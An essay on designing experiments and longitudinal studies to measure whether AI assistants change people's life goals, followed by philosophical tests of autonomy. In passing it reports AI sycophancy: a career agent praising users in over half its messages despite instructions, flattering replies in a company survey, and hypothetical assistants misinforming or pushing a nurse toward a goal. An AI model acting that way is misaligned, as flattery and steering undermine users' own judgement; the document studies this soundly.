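Researchers have to decide exactly what to compare before they set up a comparison group. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that researchers should state the *estimand* of every quantitative study, the exact quantity they want to estimate, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. For the nurse, a natural estimand is the difference between the goals she would pursue after talking to the assistant and those she would pursue without that conversation.

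### With the AI and without it

To calculate a difference, researchers need a number. Let *Y* be 1 if the nurse is trying to become a manager three months later and 0 if she isn't:

effect on one person = *Y*(with the AI) − *Y*(without the AI)

If she took up management only because of the assistant, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If a colleague's retirement would have given her the idea anyway, it is 1 − 1 = 0. If the conversation led her to drop a plan she would otherwise have pursued, it is 0 − 1 = −1. Nobody can measure this effect for her, because she either has the conversation or doesn't, and only one of the two values can be observed.

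Researchers can still estimate the average effect. If they assign many nurses to two groups at random, the groups will be alike at the start, apart from chance differences, and each shows roughly what would have happened to the other:

average effect = average *Y* in the AI group − average *Y* in the comparison group

If 14% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group are pursuing management after three months, the average effect is 5 percentage points. This could mean that the assistant persuaded 5 nurses in every 100, or that it persuaded 12 and discouraged 7. An average effect of zero could also occur if the assistant influenced many nurses in opposite directions and the effects canceled out. Researchers who care about any change of goal could instead compare the share of people in each group whose main goal differs from the one they recorded at the start.

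*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative to the AI. It advises against calling such trials "uplift" studies, because the word presupposes a positive effect. A trial for the nurse's case might estimate how a 30-minute conversation with one version of an assistant, compared with planning alone, affects the main goal that hospital nurses name three months later.

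### From the first list of goals to later action

Before participants have any contact with the AI, they should list their current goals, including any they have never mentioned to anyone, and say how committed they are to each and why. The AI career coach trial skipped this step. A computer should assign participants to groups only after they have answered.

While participants use the AI, the software should save the conversations so that researchers can check what the assistant did, which may differ from what it was instructed to do. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,930 messages from a trial of a career reflection agent. In the larger of its two studies, the researchers had told the agent to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2% of its messages. They had also told it not to be overly agreeable, but it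 offered praise or reassurance in 51.7%.

Researchers should then ask the same neutral question about goals again, outside the conversation. If the assistant draws up the final list of goals, the researchers may only be recording what it wrote.

Two coders who don't know which group anyone was in can then compare each person's lists and mark each later goal as an old goal, a new means to an old goal, or a new goal. Hiding the group labels may not be enough, because AI-assisted goals often have a recognizable style. In the coach trial, Schimpf and colleagues had a language model score how specific each goal was, without telling it who had set the goal. Goals from the coach group averaged 2.04 out of 4, compared with 0.75 for people who had no support. A coder could guess the group just from the dates and numbers in the goals, so someone else should first shorten every goal to a few plain words.

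If there are too many goals for people to code, a model can code them once researchers have checked it against human coders. Nepal and colleagues had two people independently code the same 200 messages and used a model for each category only if it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

The last step is to check what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice (*d* = 0.91), but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 with no advice. The donations were real if the participant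 won, so they are better evidence than a rating. For the nurse, researchers could offer free places on a wound-care workshop and a management workshop, and see which she books.

### When asking about goals changes them

Writing the first list can affect what people pursue. A nurse who writes down "finish the wound-care course" may feel bound to it, which would make the assistant look less influential than it usually is. Or listing her goals may make her notice how restless she feels and leave her more open to the assistant's suggestions. According to *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, earlier reviews found that asking people about a health behaviour has a small average effect on that behaviour, with large differences between studies.

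The comparison is still fair if the questions affect both groups equally. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways it can become unfair, one of which is that measurement gives the comparison group part of the treatment. A long questionnaire about goals and the reasons for them is already a reflection exercise, so it would give some help to a group that is supposed to get none.

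French and colleagues also recommend taking identical measurements in every group. Maier and colleagues instead asked only the people about to receive advice for an initial, non-binding preference. Any difference between these people and the group without advice could therefore come partly from having stated a preference first.

Researchers can test for such effects with a *Solomon four-group design*, which randomizes people twice. Half use the AI and half don't, and within each half, only some answer the first questionnaire. Everyone answers the later one. The influence of the first questionnaire is then:

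(AI − comparison, with first questionnaire) − (AI − comparison, without it)

*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies of this kind. In one, Norwegian students trained to teach their peers about sex, and six months later researchers asked whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex. The table shows the share who said yes.

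| | With first questionnaire | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 70% | 43% |
| Not trained | 51% | 52% |
| Difference | +19 points | −9 points |

An ordinary trial would have included only the first column, and the training would have looked useful. The two differences are 28 points apart, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 49 points, but the smallest group had only 49 people. After a year, the pattern was weaker and no longer significant. In another study, home visits to encourage cervical screening seemed to raise attendance by 6 points among women who had had a first interview and by 13 points among those who had not, but the reported test of this interaction was not significant. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether first questionnaires generally bias trials.

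Without a first list, researchers can't tell whether an individual's goal is new, so they need an outcome they can measure in all four groups, such as the share of people who name management. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* illustrates the usual analysis, in which researchers first test whether the treatment effect depends on the questionnaire and combine the groups if it doesn't. That first test requires a larger sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

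French and colleagues therefore reserve the full design for trials with several warning signs, such as participants spending more time being measured than being treated. That could easily happen with a twenty-minute chat. A simpler precaution is to collect the first list a few weeks early, among unrelated questions, and not collect it from a small random group.

### What should the comparison group do?

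The estimated effect of an AI depends on what the other group does instead.

| Comparison group | What the difference estimates | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The whole effect of providing the AI | Whether any period of reflection would have done the same |
| Written reflection on the same questions | What conversation adds to reflection | Which feature of the conversation matters |
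| Fixed AI-written text | What the exchange adds to reading | Whether the text also changes goals |
| Human adviser | How the AI's influence differs from a person's | Whether both change goals, or neither does |
| Same AI with other instructions | The effect of the change in instructions | Whether the AI changes goals under both sets of instructions |

To estimate the effect of AI on ordinary life, researchers could ask the comparison group to plan however they normally would without AI, rather than barring them from all help. Few people plan a career change without help. Without an AI assistant, the nurse might have asked her sister or searched the web.

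Written reflection is a stricter comparison. In the trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed, both groups answered nearly identical career questions over four days, either with the agent or in an online journal. In the larger study, people who had used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and more doubtful about them than the journal group. Since the topics were the same, something about the conversations probably caused the difference. The journal prompted people for each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when they hesitated, and the more often it pressed them, the more doubt they tended to report. This is only a correlation, and people who were already unsure may have prompted more questions.

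Rahman and colleagues compared live models with fixed AI-written text. To keep the two conditions similar, they presented the fixed text in the same chat window and under the same "Thinking partner" label as the live models.

Human advisers are harder to match to an AI. Maier and colleagues truthfully told participants that there was no deception, yet only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed it. The human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. The human advisers were also untrained fellow participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an AI compares with a careers counsellor.

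The best way to study an assistant's design is often to compare the same assistant under different instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares two chatbots whose instructions were identical except that one also had to help participants feel confident about the option they were leaning towards. Each participant completed several tasks with each chatbot and several with none, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across all three conditions. Testing each person in every condition is efficient for small, separate decisions, but it would work badly for life goals because participants can't forget the first conversation before they start the second.

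Researchers also need to test instructions in live conversations. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to human advisers' average of £35.90.

### A goal raised at random

Even a good comparison group doesn't show which part of a conversation changed someone's goals. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) explains that this is difficult to isolate when the treatment is free text, because researchers can't test the same text with and without a feature. If the assistant mentions management, for example, the rest of the conversation will change too.

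Researchers can, however, randomize whether the assistant raises a particular goal and count everything that follows as part of the effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial that controlled content in this way, by giving some participants personal topics to discuss with ChatGPT each day and others impersonal ones.

The candidate goal should be harmless, cheap and easy to abandon, such as taking a regular walk outdoors. Researchers would include only people who had not listed it as a goal. They would instruct the assistant to suggest it once to a random half of the participants, in a fixed sentence, at a natural point in the conversation. The assistant would suggest something unrelated to goals to the other half, such as a short break, so that both groups receive a suggestion. Two weeks later, all participants would list their goals again.

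Suppose that 30% of people list regular walks when the assistant raised them and 18% do when it didn't. Then:

uptake = 30% − 18% = 12 percentage points

With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 20 points. Without the 18% baseline, a reader of the transcripts might credit the assistant with all 30%. If the suggestion didn't discourage anyone from listing walking, 18 of every 30 people who listed it after the suggestion would have done so anyway, but the experiment can't identify which ones.

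The assistant will sometimes fail to make the suggestion. Researchers should keep people who didn't hear it in their original group, because the assistant may have skipped the suggestion when someone complained of a bad knee. If it suggested walking in 80% of the conversations where it was told to and in none of the others, the effect among people who heard the suggestion is 12 / 0.8 = 15 points. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the suggestion.

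### Is uptake harmful?

A good adviser would also lead people to take up new goals. Some of the people who start walking may have needed only a reminder, and they may enjoy it for years. To judge whether the new goal is a person's own, researchers would still need to look at that person's reasons, their earlier interests and who controls what they do.

Researchers could learn more by varying how well the suggested goal suits each person. The assistant could suggest either a goal that matches the interests someone recorded earlier or one that doesn't. If this increased uptake by 20 percentage points for suitable goals and 4 for unsuitable ones, people would appear to be choosing among its suggestions. An increase of 12 points for both would be more worrying, although the average is the same.

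Informed consent is difficult because people who know which suggestion is being tested may respond to it differently. Researchers can tell participants beforehand that the assistant may suggest goals for research purposes and that a full explanation will come later. Rahman and colleagues told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing AI models. Afterwards, they said they had been measuring changes in values and let participants withdraw their data.

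In a study of goals, debriefing should also show each person the suggestion and explain that chance decided whether she received it. Researchers should make it easy for her to drop the goal if she wants to. They can't debrief her until the final measurement, so she could spend weeks pursuing a goal because of a random assignment. That may be acceptable for a goal like walking but not for a change of career, so the safest experiments provide the least evidence about the nurse's decision.

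Live conversations also need safeguards. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every message from their adviser before participants saw it, and replaced any the model flagged as potentially harmful. They later reviewed the adviser's messages and found that 0.09% might have contained harmful advice.

### How many people does it take?

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

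*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For a *d* of 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. The exact calculation gives 176, the figure Chi and colleagues used to plan their experiment on AI-written goals. If 30% of people will drop out, researchers need to recruit 176 / 0.7, or about 252 per group. At their two-week follow-up, Chi and colleagues had groups of 169 and 163 people, slightly too few for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.3.

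The choice of comparison group also affects how many people a trial needs, because halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. In the coach trial, the difference in progress between the coach and the questionnaire was only 0.08. Detecting an effect that small would take about 2,450 people per group, but the trial analysed about 110.

For percentages, the corresponding formula is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

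With 30% and 18%, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.148) / 0.0144, or about 195 people per group. If the true uptake were 6 points instead of 12, researchers would need about 720 per group.

A first measurement can reduce the required sample size, which is one reason to accept the risk that it changes people's answers. If scores before and after correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by roughly 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.5, 176 people per group become 132. In the donation experiment, going by the published statistics, the first preference and the final donation had a correlation of about 0.83, so about 55 people per group would be enough.

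### Guessing the hypothesis

Participants who work out that a study is about AI influence may list the suggested goal to be helpful, or leave it out to show their independence. Researchers can make guessing harder by placing the goal questions in a separate survey with other topics. Before the debriefing, they should also ask participants what they thought the study was about. But removing everyone who guessed correctly could unbalance the groups, since people who heard the suggestion are more likely to guess. It is safer to report the results for everyone and then check whether they differ among those who didn't guess.

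### Choosing the analysis in advance

Researchers studying goal ownership will be tempted to measure many outcomes, such as new goals, reasons, feelings of ownership, memory and action. If the AI has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

One solution is to name a single main outcome. Another is Holm's correction, which Rahman and colleagues used. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05 / *m*, the next with 0.05 / (*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that isn't below its threshold. Suppose three outcomes have *p*-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The first is below its threshold of 0.0167, but the second is above its threshold of 0.025, so only the first outcome counts as significant even though all three *p*-values are below 0.05.

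Researchers can commit to these choices through *preregistration*, filing a public, dated plan before they see the data. The plan should state the estimand, the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Schimpf and colleagues preregistered their coach trial but not its analysis of goals outside work, so that result needs a new trial to confirm it.

The plan should also include the rules for coding goals, with examples that distinguish a new goal from a new means to an old one. Researchers who settle borderline cases after seeing the results could make an effect appear or disappear.

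## How can goals be followed over months of AI use?

A trial that ends after two weeks can't show what happens to a goal in the third month. By then, the nurse may have found her own reasons for wanting to be a manager, or she may have stopped thinking about it. People who received AI-written goals felt no more ownership of them two weeks later, but internalization may take longer. A study with only one late measurement would also miss brief effects, like the value shift that faded within a single session.

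Habits can also build up too slowly for a short study to detect. In the chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected, the odds that someone's personal question was a request for the AI to make a decision rose by about 24% a year. At that rate, the odds would rise by less than 1% in two weeks. Repetition matters because, according to Anthropic, severe distortion most often involves people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions. An MIT Media Lab trial of ChatGPT use with nearly 1,000 people lasted four weeks and focused on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence.

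### Lists, prompts and logs

Psychologists track goals over time using lists of *personal projects* and *strivings*. Personal projects are things a person is working on now, such as passing a wound-care course. Strivings are things the person typically tries to do, such as being patient with frightened people. Projects start and finish within months, while strivings tend to last, so a new project that serves an old striving is a smaller change than a new striving. Researchers who collect only projects would find many changes even in people who don't use AI.

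Monthly lists leave out how people reach their decisions. To record this, researchers can send short questions during the day, a method called experience sampling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used eleven daily questionnaires to ask people about mood, work and social contact. To study goals, researchers could ask the nurse whether she has decided anything about her plans today and, if so, whom or what she consulted first. Over several months, her answers would show whether she increasingly turns to the assistant before she has formed a view.

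Researchers also need logs, since most people who donated their histories to Cheng and colleagues had misjudged how they mainly used AI. The donation tool labelled each message and gave participants a file of labels and dates, without the conversation text, that they could inspect before sharing. A similar tool could search for the goals on a participant's list and report when each first came up and whether the participant or the AI mentioned it.

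Few people donate their histories, however. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 met the criteria, which included regular personal use of AI, and 52 completed the study. People willing to hand over years of private conversations may also make decisions differently from other users.

### Is it still the same goal?

If the nurse writes "finish the wound-care course" in January and "get certified in wound care by June" in April, she has reworded her goal. Researchers need rules to distinguish this from real changes:

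| What she reports in April | Classification |
|---|---|
| She wants the same certificate but will study online | Revision |
| She has dropped the course to apply for a manager's job | Replacement |
| She has dropped the course and has no new goal in its place | Abandonment |
| She wants the certificate and also a manager's job | Addition |
| She has passed the course | Completion |

At each survey, participants should first write a new list of goals without seeing the old one, since people who see their earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent. The software can then show them the old goals and ask them to link each one to a new goal or explain what happened to it. Two coders should classify the same pairs of old and new goals without seeing the participants' links. Participants know what they meant but may play down a change of direction, so researchers should follow up with them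 when the coders disagree with their answers.

Comparing the wording automatically would be risky, because an old goal can look new if an assistant has polished the nurse's sentence. A new goal can also look like the old one, since "apply for the manager's job" and "turn down the manager's job" share most of their words.

Each time, participants should rate their reasons for all their earlier goals, including those they have dropped. Suppose the nurse's self-concordance score is +3 for the wound-care course in January and +4 for management in April. The one-point rise is between two different goals, so it cannot show internalization. If she also rates the course in April and gives it +3 again, she has left a goal that still suits her as well as before. If its score has fallen to −2, she no longer wants it, regardless of her interest in management. To study internalization, researchers would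 track her reasons for pursuing management from month to month and check whether her conviction grows.

### Anthropic's survey of its users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is one of the few studies to follow AI users for months. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of how they used Claude. It measured life satisfaction and three areas based on self-determination theory. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) lists these areas as capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships.

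Anthropic also scored how intentionally people used AI. In March, 86% said using it was a deliberate choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. People who used AI more intentionally scored higher on self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Time spent on Claude.ai was almost unrelated to any of these.

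Some people rate everything highly, which would produce correlations like these. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the report, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear after Anthropic adjusted for this habit, while the other two weakened.

The self-knowledge questions come closest to measuring goal ownership. For example, 74% of participants said they rely on their own judgement when they make decisions, and this did not change significantly by September. But someone who misremembers an assistant's idea as her own could sincerely agree with that statement. Participants became significantly less likely to say that they controlled their AI use and had chosen it deliberately, although the overall intentionality score did not change significantly.

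The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it can't show what caused the changes. Anthropic wrote its own questions, though public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem said that using validated measures would have been fairly easy (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). The company also has a stake in the results.

### Which came first, the doubt or the AI?

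If a similar survey found that people who use AI more have less self-concordant goals, the AI might be steering them towards goals that don't suit them. Their poorly fitting goals might also have led them to the AI, since people who are unsure what they want have more reason to ask for advice. Anthropic similarly suggests, about its own results, that people who know themselves well may find it easier to decide when and how to use AI.

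Comments from participants in Cheng and colleagues' study suggest two ways AI use and uncertainty could be linked without either affecting the other. One participant said they relied on AI because they doubted themselves a lot, which sounds like a lasting trait. Another asked the AI to make decisions during stressful periods and preferred to work things out alone once life had calmed down. In that case, the same person's AI use and uncertainty would rise and fall together.

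### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can remove the influence of lasting traits by comparing each person's months with her own average. Here are invented figures for the nurse and a less confident colleague:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, weekly hours with AI | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Nurse, self-concordance | +5 | +6 | +5.5 |
| Colleague, weekly hours with AI | 8 | 10 | 9 |
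| Colleague, self-concordance | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

The colleague uses AI for six more hours a week than the nurse and scores 5 points lower, so AI use looks harmful. Yet both women score a point higher in the month when they use it for two more hours. A model that separates the two patterns looks like this:

score = *a* + *b* × (her average use) + *w* × (this month's use − her average use) + other influences

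Here *b* describes the difference between people and *w* the change within a person. In this example, *b* is −5/6 (about −0.83) points per hour and *w* is +0.5. A study that ignored the distinction would produce an estimate that mixes the two.

Between Anthropic's two surveys, changes in how much people used Claude were mostly unrelated to changes in their well-being, Huxiu reports. Anthropic adds that people may respond very differently to heavier use, which an average would hide.

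Within-person models still need strong assumptions. They remove the influence of lasting traits but not of anything that changes from month to month, such as stress or workload. They also don't show whether AI use or a change in goals came first within the same month. Researchers can check whether use in March predicts a change in goals in April, but the time between surveys has to match how quickly AI use affects goals. If an assistant's influence peaks after one week and fades after three, monthly surveys will mostly miss it.

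People whose AI use never varies contribute nothing to *w*. That includes people who ask an assistant about every decision, who may be the most heavily influenced. And if a conversation permanently changed the nurse's goals before the first survey, the effect is already part of her average, so *w* misses it.

### A follow-up of 98 students

Cao and Ma (2024), in *Establishing self-concordant goals*, tried to infer a direction of influence from two surveys of Chinese university students, taken three months apart. They studied *ego identity*, a person's settled sense of who she is and what she is committed to. In each survey, 98 students named their main goal, rated their reasons for it and answered questions about their identity.

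Cao and Ma used a *cross-lagged model*, which tests whether each measure predicts the other later, after adjusting for the starting levels of both. Identity at the first survey predicted self-concordance at the second (standardized coefficient 0.21), but self-concordance did not significantly predict later identity (0.08). They concluded that identity causes self-concordance.

The study's evidence is too weak to show that one direction is stronger than the other. Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.09, so if the two estimates are independent, the 0.13 difference between them has a standard error of about 0.13. The model fitted the data perfectly only because it had enough free parameters to fit any data of this kind.

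Lasting differences between students could explain the whole pattern. Each student may have a stable level of identity and a related, stable level of self-concordance, both measured with some error. The two should then correlate about equally whether researchers measure them in the same survey or three months apart. The four correlations in the study were 0.23, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.19, and differences of this size are well within what chance would produce in a sample this small. If all four were really 0.26, the cross-lagged coefficients would be about 0.16 and 0.13, even if neither trait influenced the other. A version of the model that separates lasting differences from change within a person needs at least three surveys, and Cao and Ma had two.

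They also asked students for their main goal again each time and did not report whether it had changed. A student whose score rose might have grown to like her goal or chosen a better one. A study of AI use that copied this design would not show whether people's goals had changed, which is the main result it would need.

### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, but most people who would join a long study already use it. Zhao and colleagues therefore recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

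People in the 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those in the one-day group. They also reported more in-person contact (0.18) and slightly more social support (0.10). There was no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

These effects are small but surprising, because the participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. For a study of goals, this means giving up AI also changes who else influences a person.

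Zhao and colleagues measured how well people's need for autonomy was satisfied in their lives in general, but did not measure goals. The 14-day group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher at the later follow-up, but not at the end of the break. The follow-up result was on the threshold of significance after adjustment for multiple tests.

The design would be easy to adapt. Before the random assignment, participants would list their goals and rate their reasons for pursuing them. During the break, they would answer daily prompts about new decisions and whom they had consulted. They would list their goals again at the end of the break and a month later, and researchers would compare how many goals each group had added, replaced or abandoned.

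However, a break from AI can't undo what has already happened. If the nurse began wanting to be a manager in March and gives up AI in May, she will probably still want to be one at the end of May. Similar nurses in the one-day group probably would too, so the lack of a difference between the groups would not show that the AI had no part in her goal. The experiment would test whether her goal depends on continued use. Even if the groups did differ, the result would be ambiguous, because she might drop the goal when the assistant stops encouraging her or just because she can't finish the application without its help.

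To measure how AI first changes people's goals, researchers would need participants who have not started using it. Zhao and colleagues note that such people are becoming harder to find.

### People who stop answering

Long studies lose participants, often for reasons connected to the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people adopt a goal an AI suggested, and half later abandon it. If 60% of those who kept the goal answer the final survey but only 30% of those who abandoned it do, the researchers will hear from 300 people who kept it and 150 who abandoned it. They would conclude that 67% kept the goal, when the true figure is 50%.

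Only 28% of Anthropic's participants answered the second survey. If 67% of them reported keeping a goal, the share among everyone who started could be from 19% to 91%, depending on how the others would have answered.

Unequal dropout can also bias a randomized experiment. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money may explain the gap, since people who complied received a bonus of $80 for 14 days and $5.71 for one. The researchers gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left, and got similar results. This method corrects only for measured differences, so it can't account for a change since the last survey, such as a participant giving up her goal and being too embarrassed to report it.

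Comparing the starting scores of people who stay and people who leave has the same weakness. Cao and Ma found no significant differences and assumed that students dropped out at random, but only 27 left, too few to detect a moderate difference. It would be better to pay everyone equally for each survey and to send those who miss one a single question about whether they are still pursuing their goal.

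### When the assistant or the scale changes

An assistant can change during a study even if its name stays the same. Huxiu reports that in Anthropic's study, the share of conversations with clearly flattering replies fell from 8% in the spring to 1% in September among women, and from 2.6% to 0.5% among men. Anthropic thinks its work to reduce flattery may be partly responsible. Participants who answered both surveys were therefore using a different assistant by the second one.

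Researchers could use one fixed version of the AI throughout, but their results might describe a product that nobody uses any more. If they study the ordinary product, they should record the model version for each conversation and send the product the same test messages every month. Starting groups of participants at different times also helps. If an update in June affects goals, everyone's answers should shift in June, whereas an effect of long use should appear after the same number of months in each group.

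People can also change how they use a rating scale, which psychologists call *recalibration*. In January, the nurse might rate her belief in the wound-care course as 6 out of 7. After meeting colleagues who are passionate about wound care, she might rate the same level of belief as 4.

People can also come to understand a question differently over time. In Anthropic's study, average self-rated capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Yet participants who said they had handed a skill over to AI, or had lost one, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. If so, someone could take "capable" to mean "capable alone" in March and "capable with Claude" in September.

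Researchers could ask people to re-rate their past selves by today's standards, but the experiment with opinionated writing assistants suggests that AI can alter those recollections. A safer check is to have participants rate the same short description of an invented person each time. For example, Maria takes a course because her manager wants her to, although she sees some point in it. The nurse rates Maria's conviction 5 in January and 4 in July, and her own conviction 5 both times. Then:

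adjusted change = (5 − 4) − (5 − 5) = +1

Her standards seem to have risen, so her conviction may have grown even though her rating stayed the same. This inference holds only if she applies the same standards to Maria as to herself.

### A six-month schedule

Paying people $40 a week to avoid AI for six months, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks, would cost more than $1,000 each. A cheaper plan is to follow people's ordinary use and randomize a short break in the middle:

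| When | What participants do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the start | List their projects and strivings, rate their reasons, and report their interests and value priorities | A starting point for later comparisons |
| Every month | Write a new list, link it to the old one, and rate every earlier goal and two invented people | Tracking changes of goal, reasons and standards |
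| One week in months 1, 3 and 6 | Answer two short prompts a day | Finding out whom they consult before deciding |
| Throughout | Share labelled logs that include the model version | Checking when each goal first came up |
| Start of month 4 | Avoid AI for 14 days or one day, at random | Testing whether goals depend on continued use |
| End of month 6 | Choose a free workshop, then take the source-memory test | Checking action and memory |

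The workshop choice comes before the memory test because the test would reveal what the study is about. The 42 daily prompts could make people more careful about asking an AI first, so a random third of participants should not receive them. Researchers should also analyse the months before the two-week break from AI separately, since participants who took the break may use AI differently afterwards.

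Six months is long enough for the nurse to apply for a manager's job but probably not to find out whether she likes it. Researchers could use a short survey a year later to ask her whether she is still pursuing the goal and whether she would choose it again.

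## When is a changed goal still the person's own?

Suppose a well-run trial shows that the assistant led the nurse to take up management. She may still have lost nothing, because teachers, friends and good advisers also change people's goals, and people often thank them for it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman points out that other people and circumstances shape everyone's values. So a useful test of whether a goal is a person's own must be one that the goal can pass even if somebody else suggested it. Philosophers mostly look for such a test in theories of autonomy, by which they mean acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own.

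### Frankfurt's willing addict

Harry Frankfurt's test relies on people's desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. The second never considers which of his desires he would like to act on. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that the third addict has made his will his own and takes the drug freely, although he could not have stopped.

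By this test, management is the nurse's own goal if she wants her desire to be a manager to guide what she does, no matter who suggested it. This explains why a person's goals can still be her own after she takes good advice. A nurse who applies out of shame would rather have a different motive, so the goal isn't her own even if management was her idea.

However, the test is easy to pass. Frankfurt allows that people may form these higher-order desires on a whim, so they need not have accepted any reasons for the goal. He also doesn't require their beliefs to be true. A nurse who wants the job because the assistant overstated the salary could pass.

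Critics also imagine a hypnotist who implants a desire together with the person's approval of it. Adding another level of approval wouldn't help, because the hypnotist could implant that too. Frankfurt partly accepts this. He says that if someone had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, that person and the addict might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. His position is consistent, but the test then cannot distinguish a nurse who thought about management for a week from one whose assistant kept pushing her toward it until she was glad to want it.

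Frankfurt also distinguishes acting of one's own free will from having a free will. Someone with a free will could act on a different desire if she wanted to, but the willing addict could not. To measure this, researchers could find people who have come to regret an AI-suggested goal and check whether they manage to drop it.

### Christman's test of history

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman argues that how a desire arose also matters. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Someone who is alienated from a desire wants to reject it and feels that it constrains her from outside. A person can have mixed feelings about a desire without being alienated from it.

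Christman describes a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers tortured her, and she has forgotten the torture. If she would reject the cause if she learned this, her autonomy is in question. But people can dislike how they acquired a trait and still accept the trait. Someone may think his parents were too strict and still be content with how he turned out. The nurse might be annoyed that the assistant flattered her and still want to be a manager.

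Christman adds two conditions. The reflection must not be rigged to produce a particular answer, as it would be if drugs, intimidation or a very narrow education prevented someone from considering alternatives. The person also needs minimally accurate information, so a nurse whom the assistant had seriously misinformed about the job might not count as autonomous even if she was content. Skilful persuasion can be compatible with autonomy if she would stand by the goal once she saw how the assistant had persuaded her.

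This is a better test than Frankfurt's for studying AI influence, but it can miss very deep influence. Christman's earlier version, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, was whether the person would have resisted the desire's development had she attended to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Paul Benson's objection to that version. A successful student spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on it. She probably would not have resisted this idea even if she had noticed herself absorbing it. The newer version has the same weakness, since she may not feel alienated from the idea now.

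Reflection can also lead people to reject desires that are their own. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin but, because of his marriage and religious upbringing, persuades himself that he feels only friendly concern. The nurse might be so embarrassed to have taken career advice from a chatbot that she gives up a goal that suits her.

### Preferences adapted to limited options

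Both tests concern the person's own attitudes, which her circumstances may have shaped. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. He called such preferences *adaptive* when people form them unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something they can't have. A preference isn't adaptive in this sense if it changed because the person learned something that gave them a reason to change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of Vasanti, an Indian woman who regarded her husband's violence as painful but part of a woman's lot.

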